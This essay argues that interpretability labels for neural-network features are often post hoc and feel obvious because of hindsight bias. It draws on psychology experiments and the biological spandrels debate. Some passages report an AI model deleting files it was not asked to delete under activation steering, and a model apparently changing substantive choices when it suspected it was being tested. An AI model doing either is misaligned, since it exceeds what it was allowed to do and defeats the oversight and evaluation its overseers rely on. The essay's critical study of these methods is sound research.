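# Guarding mechanistic interpretability against explanations that only seem obvious afterward

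## Opening up a network and explaining what is found

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs, by identifying its internal parts and what they do. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) describe the aim as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand, much as an engineer might work back from a compiled program to the logic behind it. This is needed because nobody writes those algorithms. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

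Researchers look inside a trained network, notice a pattern and explain it. Because they have already seen the result, almost any tidy explanation can look obvious. This is partly due to hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable once one knows it. Proposed safeguards include control tests, predictions written down before anyone looks, experiments that alter the network, and blind trials on networks whose workings someone else already knows.

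### What a trained network contains

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. Its basic element is the unit, or neuron. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative results into zero:

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

During training, a program adjusts the weights in small steps, over a very large number of examples, until the network's outputs come close to the right ones. After that, the weights stay the same for every input. A unit's activation, a, is the number it produces for a given input, and it changes from one input to the next. A unit "fires" when its activation is clearly above zero.

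Units are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of earlier layers. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, first splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, often thousands of them. Every layer then adds something to each list. Blocks of ordinary units process each token's list separately, while attention heads carry information between tokens. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give the tokens before it and brings over a mixture of their information in those proportions. In "the tenant shall return her keys", a head might carry information from "tenant" to "her". After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into probabilities for the next token.

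Anyone with a copy of the network can read all these numbers and overwrite any of them while the network runs, but it is hard to say what they stand for.

### Features, sparse autoencoders and circuits

Researchers found units in image networks that respond to curves, which fits the natural first guess that each unit stands for one thing. But many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. According to the leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more things than it has units by giving each thing a direction, which is a particular pattern of proportions across many units. The directions overlap slightly, but this does little harm as long as only a few of the things are present at once.

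A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that researchers take to stand for something, such as "legal text". In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) criticize the field for using the word both for the internal part and for the thing outside the network, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the internal part the vehicle and the thing it represents the content. The distinction is useful because researchers can measure the vehicle directly, but the label they give it is a claim about its content.

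To find features in superposition, researchers most often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. They record the activations x at one layer while the model reads a great deal of text. The autoencoder's first half turns each x into a much longer list of numbers f₁, f₂, …, one for each dictionary entry and nearly all of them zero. The second half tries to rebuild the original from the entries that remain:

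x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + constant

Each d here is a direction, and so a candidate feature. In the common version, training minimizes the sum of the rebuilding error |x − x̂|² and a penalty proportional to f₁ + f₂ + …, which keeps most entries at zero. Nobody specifies the features in advance, and the ones the autoencoder learns have no names.

The features a researcher gets to label depend partly on earlier choices, such as the autoencoder's training data and the size of its dictionary. Sharkey and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on general text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat conversations had one. A larger dictionary can split one feature into several narrower ones. Williams and colleagues note that researchers have no principled basis for preferring one division to another, and they doubt that a single correct division exists.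 An autoencoder also loses information when it reconstructs a model's activations. When researchers replaced activations in OpenAI's GPT-4 with the output of an autoencoder that had 16 million dictionary entries, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

A circuit is a set of connected parts said to carry out a particular behaviour of the network. If the network is treated as a graph of nodes and weighted connections, a circuit is a subgraph containing some of each. In an image network, a circuit might run from curve detectors to units for more complex shapes. Researchers claim more when they describe a circuit than when they apply a label, because they specify which parts matter for the behaviour and what passes between them, and imply that the other parts do not matter much.

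### The "legal language" unit

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three stages, in which researchers decompose the network into parts, describe the parts and validate the descriptions. A typical interpretability claim, such as "this unit represents legal language", comes from the describing stage.

A researcher picks a unit in the middle of a language model (a sparse autoencoder feature would also do). She runs a million passages of text through the model, sorts them by the unit's activation and reads the top twenty. All twenty are contracts, including leases, loan agreements and a software licence. She labels the unit "legal language" and moves on to the next one. The label feels obvious, and it is hard to think of an alternative.

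Her procedure is the simplest way to describe a part of a network, and it is widely used. But she knows only that twenty contracts strongly activate the unit.

She does not know what else activates it. Suppose that 5,000 of the million passages are legal texts, and that the unit fires on 40,000 passages, of which 1,000 are legal. Then 39 out of every 40 passages that activate the unit have nothing to do with law, and the unit does not fire on four out of five legal passages. The top twenty could still all be contracts. If one counts the unit simply as on or off, the correlation between label and unit is about 0.06, where 1 is a perfect match. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) makes this objection to earlier studies in which paid raters compared a label with the inputs that activated a unit most strongly. Such ratings miss weaker activations and do not test whether the unit fires on everything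 that fits the label. The paper instead scores a label by its correlation with the unit across all inputs. The field has not settled on that measure or any other. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) treats a score as a function that takes the network, a set of texts and a label and returns a number. It finds that different papers use different functions, often with no theoretical justification, so a good score means little until one knows which function produced it.

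She also doesn't know whether the network uses the unit. Its activation could rise on contracts while nothing in the later layers depends on it, or the later layers could use it for some narrower purpose, such as numbering the next clause. Reading texts shows only a correlation. To learn what the unit does, a researcher has to interfere with it, by ablation (removing its contribution) or activation patching (giving it the value it had on another input), and watch the output. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language model Claude Mythos Preview describes features with labels such as "unsafe and risky code". Despite their labels, strongly amplifying these features often made the model behave less riskily. In the main example, it stopped, flagged the task as unsafe and declined to go on. The label may well have correctly described what activates the feature, but it was a poor guide to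 the feature's effect on the model's behavior.

Labels based on numbered clauses, defined terms in capitals, very long sentences or the word "shall" would also fit all twenty texts, because contracts have all of these features. To choose between the labels, the researcher needs texts that only some of them fit, such as a court judgment without numbered clauses or a board game rulebook with many. Her choice may also depend on the collection she searches. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which people read dramatically different meanings into the same directions in BERT, a Google language model, depending on which dataset supplied the examples.

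Finally, she doesn't know how easily she could have found such a unit even if the model had none for legal language. A model has many units, a million passages include many contracts, and people are good at seeing what twenty texts have in common. Szegedy and colleagues (2014), whom Sharkey and colleagues also cite, found that even arbitrarily chosen directions yield plausible explanations. If equally tidy units turn up about as often in a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, then the tidiness of her list is no evidence that training produced a unit for legal language.

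### Post hoc, false and untested

The researcher's label is a post hoc explanation, meaning that she composed it after she knew the result. Whether it is false depends on what the network computes, and whether it is untested depends on whether anyone has checked it against a result that could have gone the other way. These three properties are easy to confuse, but a label can have one without another. If the researcher now collects 500 new legal passages and 500 others, and the unit separates them cleanly, her label is still post hoc but has passed a test. If a colleague announces, before looking at anything, that a certain attention head tracks legal terms, and turns out to be wrong, the colleague's explanation is false but not post hoc. Many labels that nobody has tested are presumably true.

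Exploration has to begin after the fact, because networks do things nobody would think to propose. One small network learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add and then subtract twelve. The network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. They would not have found it if they had been allowed to test only ideas they already had. But researchers go wrong when they publish an explanation found by exploring, or build on it, as though it had already passed a test. Sharkey and colleagues regard every such description as a hypothesis until someone validates it, and they write of their own field, "Conflating hypotheses with conclusions has regrettably been commonplace".

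Philosophers of science distinguish accommodation, which is fitting a hypothesis to data already seen, from prediction, which is using the hypothesis to say what new data will show. The explanation "legal language" was fitted to the top twenty passages, so it is an accommodation. To make a prediction from it, the researcher has to state a result that could turn out to be false, for instance that the unit will fire on at least 400 of 500 court judgments she has not yet run, and on no more than 25 of 500 news reports.

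The same Anthropic document contains an example of accommodation. Researchers pushed the model's activations along directions associated with emotions. Directions for peaceful or relaxed states made the model take destructive actions more often, such as deleting files it had not been asked to delete, and directions for frustration or paranoia made it do so less often. The company called this "somewhat unexpected" and suggested that, because people in a bad mood ruminate and feel less able to act, negative emotion may push the model to stop and think. Part of this explanation has support, since the experiments also found that the model deliberated less before acting under the positive directions and more under the negative ones. The comparison with human moods, however, is an accommodation. The opposite result could have been explained just as easily by saying that calm people take care and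 frustrated people lash out. Anthropic introduced its explanation with "We suspect", which is about as confident as the evidence allows.

The researcher ultimately wants her label to be faithful. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the network computes, as distinct from how convincing it sounds. Sharkey and colleagues make the idea practical by defining understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal with it. By that standard, twenty contracts and a feeling of obviousness are very little evidence that her label is faithful.

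Safety claims about AI models now rely on explanations of this kind. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team that the work "is needed for present-day safety work", and that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. While training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic monitored features with labels like "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", and staff reviewed the most worrying groups of transcripts that these features picked out. Anthropic also audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release using a tool that turns activations into written descriptions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, observe that these descriptions sound plausible even though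 the tool's training does not explicitly reward faithfulness, and they checked their audit findings by independent methods. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes Anthropic's published figure for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, readings of the model's internals suggested that it thought it was being tested and that this affected a substantive choice. If the label for "this is a test" fits its feature as loosely as "legal language" might fit the researcher's unit, the true share could be much higher or lower than 43%.

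## Why an explanation feels obvious once the result is known

The researcher who labelled her unit "legal language" found it hard to think of another label, though several others fitted her twenty contracts just as well. Psychologists have studied this kind of difficulty for fifty years, mostly in people judging wars, diplomatic visits or research findings. It comes partly from hindsight bias and partly from fluency, the ease with which people take something in. They can mistake that ease for truth or understanding.

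### Hindsight

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; reprinted from 1975) tested the effect of hindsight with passages of about 150 words on events that students were unlikely to know. One passage described the war between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they fought bravely on ground that suited their raids. The older British commanders were used to fighting on plains, their troops suffered from heat and cold, and their officers learned caution only after several defeats. The war could have ended in a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement.

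Fischhoff divided the students at random into five groups. One group read only the passage. The other four read the same passage with an added final sentence saying which of the four outcomes had really happened. Each of these groups read a different outcome, so three of the four received a false report. All the students then estimated from the passage how probable each outcome had been.

| Outcome | Estimate by students who heard no outcome | Estimate by students who heard that this outcome happened |
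|---|---|---|
| British victory (what really happened) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Each figure is the average for 20 students at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem. All the students read the same account of the war, yet the four estimates in the right-hand column add up to about 171%.

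Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events and six versions of the experiment. The estimate rose in all 24, by 10.8 percentage points on average and by as much as 23.4. Both true and false reports had this effect. Hearing that an outcome had happened roughly doubled its estimated odds, and the less likely an outcome had seemed, the more the report changed people's minds. Only about 2% of the students who heard an outcome gave it a probability of 100%.

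The students also rated how relevant each fact in the passage was on a seven-point scale. In one version, students who knew no outcome rated the officers' hard-won caution 4.3 on average. Those who thought the British had won rated it 5.8, and those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. So the reported outcome changed how relevant people found the facts, as well as how likely they thought the outcome had been. A student who believed the British had won could cite the officers' caution, a real fact from the passage, as a reason for the victory.

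Some of this shift could be reasonable. If several nearly identical wars had taken place, learning how the latest one ended would be a good reason to revise one's estimate for such wars. Fischhoff grants this, and also admits that nobody can say what the right estimate for a single war would have been. The better evidence of a bias is that people do not notice the shift or cannot undo it. In a second experiment, 80 students read passages that included an outcome and were told to answer as if they had not known it. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high on average, which did not differ significantly from the original 10.8. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Those who knew an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not, and gave more reasons for their answers.

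People misremember their own predictions in the same way. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Later the same people tried to recall their answers. If they believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had, and if they believed it had not happened, they remembered giving it a lower one. After three to six months, 84% of them showed this bias, according to J. D. Trout's *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002).

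Fischhoff thinks the most likely cause is that people absorb the outcome into everything else they know about the event as soon as they hear it. They form a single coherent story so easily that they don't notice anything has changed. They may also reason backward from the outcome. Fischhoff compares this to solving a maze from the exit, which hides the places where someone starting at the entrance could have got lost.

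### When the result is a scientific finding

Scientists explaining an experiment are in much the same position as the students, since they already know how it came out. Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), in *On the Psychology of Experimental Surprises*, found hindsight effects when people judged how predictable scientific results were. Everyone read descriptions of experiments. Some people were also told the results, while others considered the same results only as possibilities. Those who knew the results found them less surprising and thought a replication more likely to give the same result, as Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023) recount in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*. Slovic and Fischhoff then had people who knew a result explain how the experiment could have come out the opposite way, which reduced the bias but did not remove it.

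False results can look obvious too. Read the Sequences, an essay collection, describes an experiment in which Daphna Baratz showed college students pairs of supposed findings, such as that people spend a larger share of their income in prosperous times, or a smaller one. Students rated both the true statement and its opposite as what they would have predicted. Trout suggests telling a colleague over lunch that psychologists have found that a person is more likely to help someone in trouble when more bystanders are present. The colleague will probably call this obvious and explain why. One can then reveal that the psychologists found the opposite.

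An explanation tends to make a finding seem even more obvious. Wong (1995), in *Research on Teaching*, asked 1,215 volunteers in Singapore and the San Francisco Bay Area about 12 findings on teaching methods. Some tried to pick the real finding out of two opposites. Others read one finding, either real or reversed, and rated how obvious it was. The rest did the same but also read an explanation, even if the finding was reversed. Volunteers could not always tell real findings from reversed ones, and they tended to rate findings as more obvious when given an explanation. Of these experiments, Wong's is closest to reading an interpretability paper, where the result and its explanation come together.

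People can also keep believing an explanation after the evidence for it is discredited. Munnich and colleagues describe a 1980 experiment by Anderson and colleagues in which people saw data suggesting either that risk-takers make better firefighters or that they make worse ones, and explained why. They still believed the conclusion they had explained after learning that the data were fake. In a 2011 study, people considered a surprising event, such as someone oversleeping on the day of an important meeting. Those given a plausible explanation (a power cut had stopped the alarm) found the event less surprising than those who had to think of one themselves.

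### How well these results have held up

By 2012 hindsight bias had featured in more than 800 scholarly papers, according to the review *Hindsight Bias* (2012). Researchers have tried to repeat the original experiments far less often, with mixed results.

Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and Slovic and Fischhoff's first with 608, and found the bias both times. FORRT, an organization that catalogues replications, lists average effects of d = 0.60 for the historical events (in its entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*) and d = 0.40 for the scientific results (in *On the psychology of experimental surprises*). The statistic d is the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the typical spread of individual answers. If the answers follow a bell curve, d = 0.40 means that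 an average person who knows the result judges it more likely than about 66% of the people who don't know it do, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

Two other teams failed to find the bias. In *Hindsight Bias*, Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025) reported a preregistered repeat of Fischhoff's experiment and concluded that it had "low replicability". Pinto (2024) also found no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and people who did not. The count of two failures against one success means little by itself, because a non-significant result can come from a small sample as easily as from an absent effect, and Chen's team had large samples.

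Munnich and colleagues tested hindsight and explanation together, and their results are the hardest to reconcile with the simple account that knowing and explaining a result makes it seem obvious. They described four psychological studies to 112 online workers and then to 166 psychology students. Some participants explained why a certain result might occur without knowing how the study had come out. Others learned that this was the actual result and explained it, and others received both the result and a ready-made explanation. Everyone then explained how the opposite could have happened, and rated how surprising the actual result was and how likely it was to recur. The team had registered the prediction that knowing the result, and especially having an explanation for it, would make the opposite harder to imagine, but it did not reliably do so. Among the online workers, those who did not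 know the results were the most surprised by all four, although the difference was clearly significant for only one. The students showed no reliable difference in surprise. Ratings of how likely the results were to recur differed significantly in only one of the eight comparisons.

The team suspects that the procedure removed the bias, because every participant had to explain the opposite result right after explaining the actual one. That would fit Slovic and Fischhoff's finding. But because every group did this, the experiment cannot show whether the step removed the bias or the bias was never there. The participants who did not know the result had also just thought up a reason for it, which may have made it seem more obvious to them too. Munnich and colleagues point out that Chen's team repeated only the first of Slovic and Fischhoff's experiments, so its successful replication does not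 show whether the bias survives when people consider the opposite result.

The evidence suggests that hindsight bias is probably real, but its size in any particular task is uncertain. For scientific results it looks moderate at most, so researchers who explain a result after seeing it have not necessarily been badly misled.

### Warnings, and reasons for the opposite

Telling people about the bias is the easiest remedy, but it doesn't seem to work. Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) concludes that warnings have no discernible effect, and says only that helping people to reconstruct how things looked beforehand "might help". This is what we would expect if people absorb the result without noticing. Someone who accepts the warning still has to work out what she would have thought, using only her present state of mind. If she writes down a prediction before she looks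 at the data, she can check what she thought instead of reconstructing it.

There is more evidence for considering the opposite, though still not much. Slovic and Fischhoff found that it reduced the bias, and Munnich's team may have eliminated the bias this way. The researcher with the contracts would ask why a unit that has nothing to do with law might still produce these twenty texts. She might then think of the numbered clauses and look for rulebooks.

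Asking people for too many reasons why an outcome could have been different can backfire. Munnich and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which Sanna and colleagues returned to the British-Gurkha war. People who had to produce two thoughts about an alternative outcome came to consider it more likely, while those who had to produce ten came to consider it less likely. Two thoughts come to mind easily, but producing ten requires a search for obscure ones, and people seem to take that difficulty as a sign that the alternative was implausible. In a 2004 study by Hirt and colleagues, imagining a different winner of a basketball division made people's judgments less biased when the alternative was easy to picture, such as another strong team, but only among people who enjoy hard thinking. For them, the benefit carried over to judgments about football and television comedies.

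If these results apply to interpretability, a researcher should look for one or two strong alternatives to her label, because listing many weak ones may make her more confident in it. But the experiments measured changes in people's opinions, and her opinion can improve while her label remains wrong. To find out which label is right, she still has to run the model on texts for which the labels predict different results.

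### Fluency and illusions of understanding

The people who struggled to find ten reasons treated the difficulty of a thought as evidence against it. People can also make the opposite mistake and take the ease of a thought as a sign that it is true, or that they understand it.

The best-known illusion of this kind concerns how everyday things work. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (Ylikoski, 2009) describes experiments that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002. Participants rated how well they understood various devices and systems on a seven-point scale. They then tried to explain in detail how some of these worked, and rated their initial understanding again. They gave another rating after answering questions that experts consider central to understanding the device, and rated their initial understanding once more after reading a short expert explanation.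 The ratings dropped strongly, and many participants were shocked by how little they knew.

General overconfidence does not explain this very well, because people judged their knowledge of facts, procedures and stories fairly accurately and overestimated mainly their grasp of explanations. Keil suggests several possible causes. People may mistake what they can see in the object in front of them for knowledge they already have. They may know what a part does and assume they also know how it does it, as when someone knows that brakes stop a car and so feels they understand the brake lines and pads. People also have difficulty testing themselves on an explanation, because it is seldom clear in advance what a complete one would look like. And they don't explain things very often, so they have little experience of failing at it.

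Irrelevant scientific detail can also make an explanation more satisfying. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of psychological phenomena, some with irrelevant neuroscience added. The extra neuroscience made explanations, especially bad ones, more satisfying to novices and students on a neuroscience course, but not to experts. A later meta-analysis of 60 experiments from 28 publications found that such material had a mild but highly significant effect on average, with large differences between experiments. It affected people's satisfaction and sense of understanding more than how convincing they found an argument or what verdict they reached as mock jurors. Neuroscience presented as text also had a stronger effect than pictures of brains.

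Pictures can make people feel that they know more. In 2017, Cardwell and colleagues reported experiments in which people rated their knowledge of a complicated process more highly when they saw a photograph that gave no information about how the process worked.

These findings are about feelings of knowledge and satisfaction. They show that an explanation can become more satisfying without becoming any better, so satisfaction alone is a poor reason to accept one. But the average effect on satisfaction was mild, and it does not show that scientists commonly accept bad explanations because of decorative detail.

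### Whether the feeling of understanding is any guide

Trout draws a much harsher conclusion, that scientists and lay people alike accept an explanation partly because it "feels right" and then stop looking. This feeling is a kind of confidence, and much of it comes from hindsight and overconfidence. The explainer connects many events to an outcome that is already known. Other ways of connecting them would have fitted as well, but once one is chosen, the outcome looks as though it had been predictable all along.

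As evidence of overconfidence, Trout cites a 1977 experiment in which people answered questions about common causes of death and gave odds that they were right. They were right 73% of the time when they gave odds of 100 to 1, and 85% to 90% of the time when they gave odds between 10,000 to 1 and a million to 1. Expertise does not seem to correct this, since physicists and economists have been overconfident about questions in their own fields. Intensive feedback can, but scientists rarely get any on their explanations.

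Trout completes the argument with examples from history. The ancient physician Galen explained melancholy by an excess of black bile, and the astronomer Ptolemy thought that the pattern of long and short days would be upset if the earth were not at the centre of the universe. Both were presumably as satisfied as anyone who has found the truth. Trout admits that Darwin found natural selection satisfying too, and was right. But if the feeling of satisfaction is reliable only when people already have a good theory, Trout sees little reason to think it adds anything to the accuracy that makes an explanation good.

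Trout's examples show that a sense of understanding can accompany a false explanation, but not how often it does. Measuring that would require counting the satisfying explanations that turned out true as well as those that turned out false. Trout asserts that people have had more counterfeit understanding than genuine understanding, but doesn't base this on such a count. Ylikoski points out that Trout cites no experiments on explanation in particular, and relies on a general tendency to overconfidence that other psychologists have disputed on methodological grounds. Rozenblit and Keil's experiments are better evidence for a similar worry because they measured people's judgments of their own explanations.

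Ylikoski nevertheless thinks the feeling is worth having. It gives people the confidence to try things, and without it they hold back. They also use it to decide when to stop searching, which they have to do at some point because complete understanding would take more time than anyone has. The pleasure of satisfying curiosity is also a reason to do science. The feeling can be useful in these ways without always being reliable, and Ylikoski calls it "highly fallible". When Ylikoski wrote, no one knew whether people could learn to make it more accurate, and research on reading comprehension gave little cause for optimism.

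The philosopher Henk de Regt (2004), in *Discussion note*, rejects Trout's view that understanding is irrelevant to knowledge. De Regt (2015) later treats understanding as a skill, the ability to use a theory to predict how something will behave. Scientists can use a theory this way only if they find it intelligible, but it does not have to be literally true, and they often learn a good deal from simplified or fictional models. This conflicts with Trout's view that accuracy is what matters.

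However, other people can check both the skill de Regt describes and understanding as Ylikoski defines it. Ylikoski says that people show they understand something by controlling it, predicting what it will do, or saying what would have happened under different conditions. Someone who can do none of these has only the feeling of understanding. The dispute therefore matters less for interpretability than it might seem. A researcher can reasonably use her sense that a label fits to decide which of a thousand units to examine first, which may save her a lot of time, but neither Ylikoski nor de Regt gives her a reason to count that sense as evidence that the label is right.

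### Feature labels, heat maps and circuit diagrams

None of these experiments tested interpretability researchers or users of AI explanations, so applying the results to explanations of neural networks is an inference, fairly safe in some cases and quite speculative in others.

The parallel is closest for feature labels. Once the researcher has decided on "legal language", she will probably see the indemnity clauses in her twenty texts as important and the numbering as incidental. If she had thought of "numbered clauses" first, she would probably have seen the numbering as important and the indemnity as incidental. Either way, she could point to something that really is in the texts, just as the students could point to the officers' caution.

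The way she collected the texts makes this worse. Fischhoff's *For Those Condemned to Study the Past* describes how people judging whether two things go together attend mostly to cases in which both are present, and less to cases in which one or both are absent. They notice when rain follows cloud-seeding, and pay less attention to rain without seeding or seeding without rain. A list of top-activating texts builds this habit into the method, because it leaves out the legal texts that don't activate the unit.

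Fischhoff also gives an example from a guide to stock charts. One chart showed how "resistance" to a price rise forms and another how "support" for one forms, but the two patterns were essentially the same until the final price movement. Each name seemed to fit because the reader already knew which way the price had gone. Similarly, Anthropic's comparison of its model's behaviour to human moods may have seemed to fit because its researchers already knew the experiment's result.

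The researcher at least had to think of her own label. Language models write other labels and descriptions in fluent prose, including those Anthropic used when it audited Claude Opus 4.6. The study of the person who overslept suggests that a ready-made explanation may leave readers less surprised than one they had to work out, and perhaps less inclined to question it. This is speculative, and a ready-made description could also help if the reader has no stake in it and is happy to see it fail.

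The case is weaker for heat maps. A heat map colours the parts of an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, according to how much they supposedly influenced the network's output. If the network labels a photograph "dog" and the map highlights the dog, the viewer can easily feel that she has seen how the network recognized it. But that impression may come mostly from the photograph, because she knows where the dog is and expects a sensible network to rely on that part of the image. Keil's suggestion that people confuse what is in front of them with what they know would explain this, as would the findings from the experiments with uninformative photographs. However, pictures of brains had less effect than text about brains, so we can't assume that pictures are always more misleading than text. A stronger reason for caution is that some kinds of heat map hardly changed in control tests when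 researchers scrambled the network's weights.

A circuit diagram can make readers overestimate how much they understand, as people do with brakes. Suppose a diagram of a language model shows an attention head labeled "finds the tenant", with an arrow to a box labeled "chooses the pronoun". The labels describe what each part supposedly does, but not how the head picks out the tenant rather than the landlord, or what it does when a lease has two tenants. Someone who follows the arrows may feel that she understands all of this. A simple way to check would be to use Rozenblit and Keil's procedure. She could rate her understanding, write down what the model will do with a lease that has two tenants and with the head removed, compare her answers with what the model does, and rate her understanding again.

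Interpretability researchers have some advantages over the people in the experiments. They are experts, and Weisberg's experts were not misled by irrelevant neuroscience. They can also rerun a network as often as they like, which is impossible with a historical event like the war of 1814. But the participants in Rozenblit and Keil's experiments could compare their explanations with an expert's, and for most parts of a neural network there is no expert explanation to compare against. Ylikoski gives the lack of such a comparison as one reason to expect illusions of understanding among scientists generally. Another is that journals have detailed rules for presenting data and methods but almost none for presenting explanations, which are often left vague or implicit in a paper's discussion section. Ylikoski offers both reasons as hypotheses and did not test them.

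One could easily test interpretability researchers directly by copying Wong's design. The experimenter would tell half of a group what really happened when someone removed an attention head, and tell the other half the reverse, each with a plausible explanation. If both halves found their result about equally obvious, the feeling of obviousness would be very weak evidence about networks. If the researchers who received the true result found it much more obvious, their intuitions would deserve more trust than the experiments on students suggest.

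## The spandrels dispute and the testing of adaptive explanations

Evolutionary biologists almost always know that a trait exists, such as an animal's horns or short arms, before they try to explain it, and they cannot rerun the history that produced it. They usually propose an adaptive hypothesis, the claim that the trait exists because it served a stated function under natural selection. Many such hypotheses are true, but a clever person can think of a function for almost any trait. Critics call an adaptive explanation supported only by its plausibility a "just-so story", after Rudyard Kipling's tales of how the leopard got its spots and the camel its hump.

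Biologists were already arguing in the nineteenth century about how far to trust adaptive explanations. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin made the best-known attack on them in 1979. Their main example of a by-product has since led people to ask a similar question about the parts of trained networks.

### Gould and Lewontin's argument

The central dome of St Mark's in Venice rests on four round arches. Where two arches meet at a right angle, they leave a tapering, roughly triangular space under the dome, which Gould and Lewontin (1979) call a spandrel in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*. A mosaic in each spandrel shows an evangelist in the wide upper part and, below him, a man who represents a biblical river and pours water into the narrowing tip. Any dome set on four arches leaves four such spaces, and Gould and Lewontin say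 the artists fitted the mosaics to them. The fit is so good that a visitor might think the builders made the spaces to hold the mosaics.

In biology, a spandrel is a trait that arose as a by-product, not because selection favoured it. It may be useful today, but that use does not explain why it exists. Gould and Lewontin thought their colleagues kept missing this, and compared them to Dr Pangloss in Voltaire's *Candide*, who believes that noses were made to carry spectacles.

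Gould and Lewontin traced the mistake to a routine in which a biologist first splits the organism into traits and gives each one a function. But organisms do not come divided into traits, and a bad division can mislead. The human chin, for example, looks like a separate trait but results from the interaction of two growing regions of the jaw. Biologists who treated it as a separate trait reached an account of its origin exactly opposite to the one most biologists favoured by 1979. When a trait turns out to be poorly designed for its assigned function, the biologist calls it a compromise with the needs of other traits, so both good and bad design end up as evidence of adaptation.

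When one adaptive story fails, another of the same kind usually replaces it. Biologists once thought that the zigzag edges of some clam shells strengthened the shell, and later that they worked as a sieve. They explained horns and tusks first as weapons against predators, then as signals in contests between males. Gould and Lewontin allow that all the newer stories may be right, but they object that the failure of the first story never led anyone to wonder whether the trait was for anything.

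A museum label in Boston described the tiny front legs of *Tyrannosaurus* as a puzzle and suggested that they helped the animal get up. Gould and Lewontin did not doubt that *Tyrannosaurus* used them for something. But its ancestors had longer front legs, so biologists need to explain why they shrank, and they may have shrunk as a side effect of growth changes that enlarged the head and hind legs. Biologists can test that idea by comparing how body parts scale with one another.

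Their most detailed case shows how little evidence biologists sometimes required for an adaptive explanation. In 1976 David Barash published an experiment on two pairs of mountain bluebirds. While the male was away, Barash put a stuffed male near the nest, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterward, at ten-day intervals. The first time, the returning male attacked the dummy and, less fiercely, his mate. The later times, he attacked the dummy less and his mate hardly at all. Barash reasoned that a rival threatens a male's paternity only before the eggs are laid, and concluded that the results were "consistent with an evolutionary interpretation".

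The attacks were weaker once there were eggs, as Barash predicted, but the male might also have recognized the dummy from last time. Barash could have tested this by showing some males the dummy for the first time after the eggs were laid. Another team then repeated the work with eastern bluebirds and found that males never attacked their mates at any stage. The team suggested that replacement mates might be scarce in their species and plentiful in Barash's, so a jealous eastern bluebird male risked losing a mate he could not easily replace. They added that any careful study would presumably be consistent with evolutionary theory. Gould and Lewontin objected that a theory that fits every possible result gets no support from any of them.

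An adaptive story can fail quickly if it contains a definite claim. The philosopher Herbert Spencer told Francis Galton that the ridges on our fingertips must protect the delicate openings of the sweat glands, which he placed in the valleys between the ridges. Galton replied that the argument was beautiful and deserved to be true, but that the openings run along the tops of the ridges.

### The alternatives to "it is for something"

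Gould and Lewontin regarded selection as the most important mechanism of evolution, as Darwin had. They listed alternatives to show what else a biologist should consider.

The first is genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene variant is, which occurs because populations are finite. Drift can make two populations different without any selection. It can also eliminate useful mutations, so a biologist cannot assume that one will spread once it has appeared. A new mutation with a selective advantage of s has a probability of only about 2s of becoming established, so one that gives its bearers a 1% advantage will be lost by chance about 98 times out of 100.

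A trait may also result from correlated growth. Some mites, flies and beetles live on fungi that are abundant but soon gone, and their females reproduce while still larvae. Gould and Lewontin think selection favoured fast reproduction and the larval body came along with it, rather than being selected for an advantage of its own.

Selection can also spread a mutation without making the species better off. For example, a mutation that doubles the number of eggs will spread even if food limits how many young survive. Good design doesn't always result from selection, either. Sponges and corals often suit the currents they live in because the current shapes them as they grow, so sponges in fast and slow water need not differ genetically.

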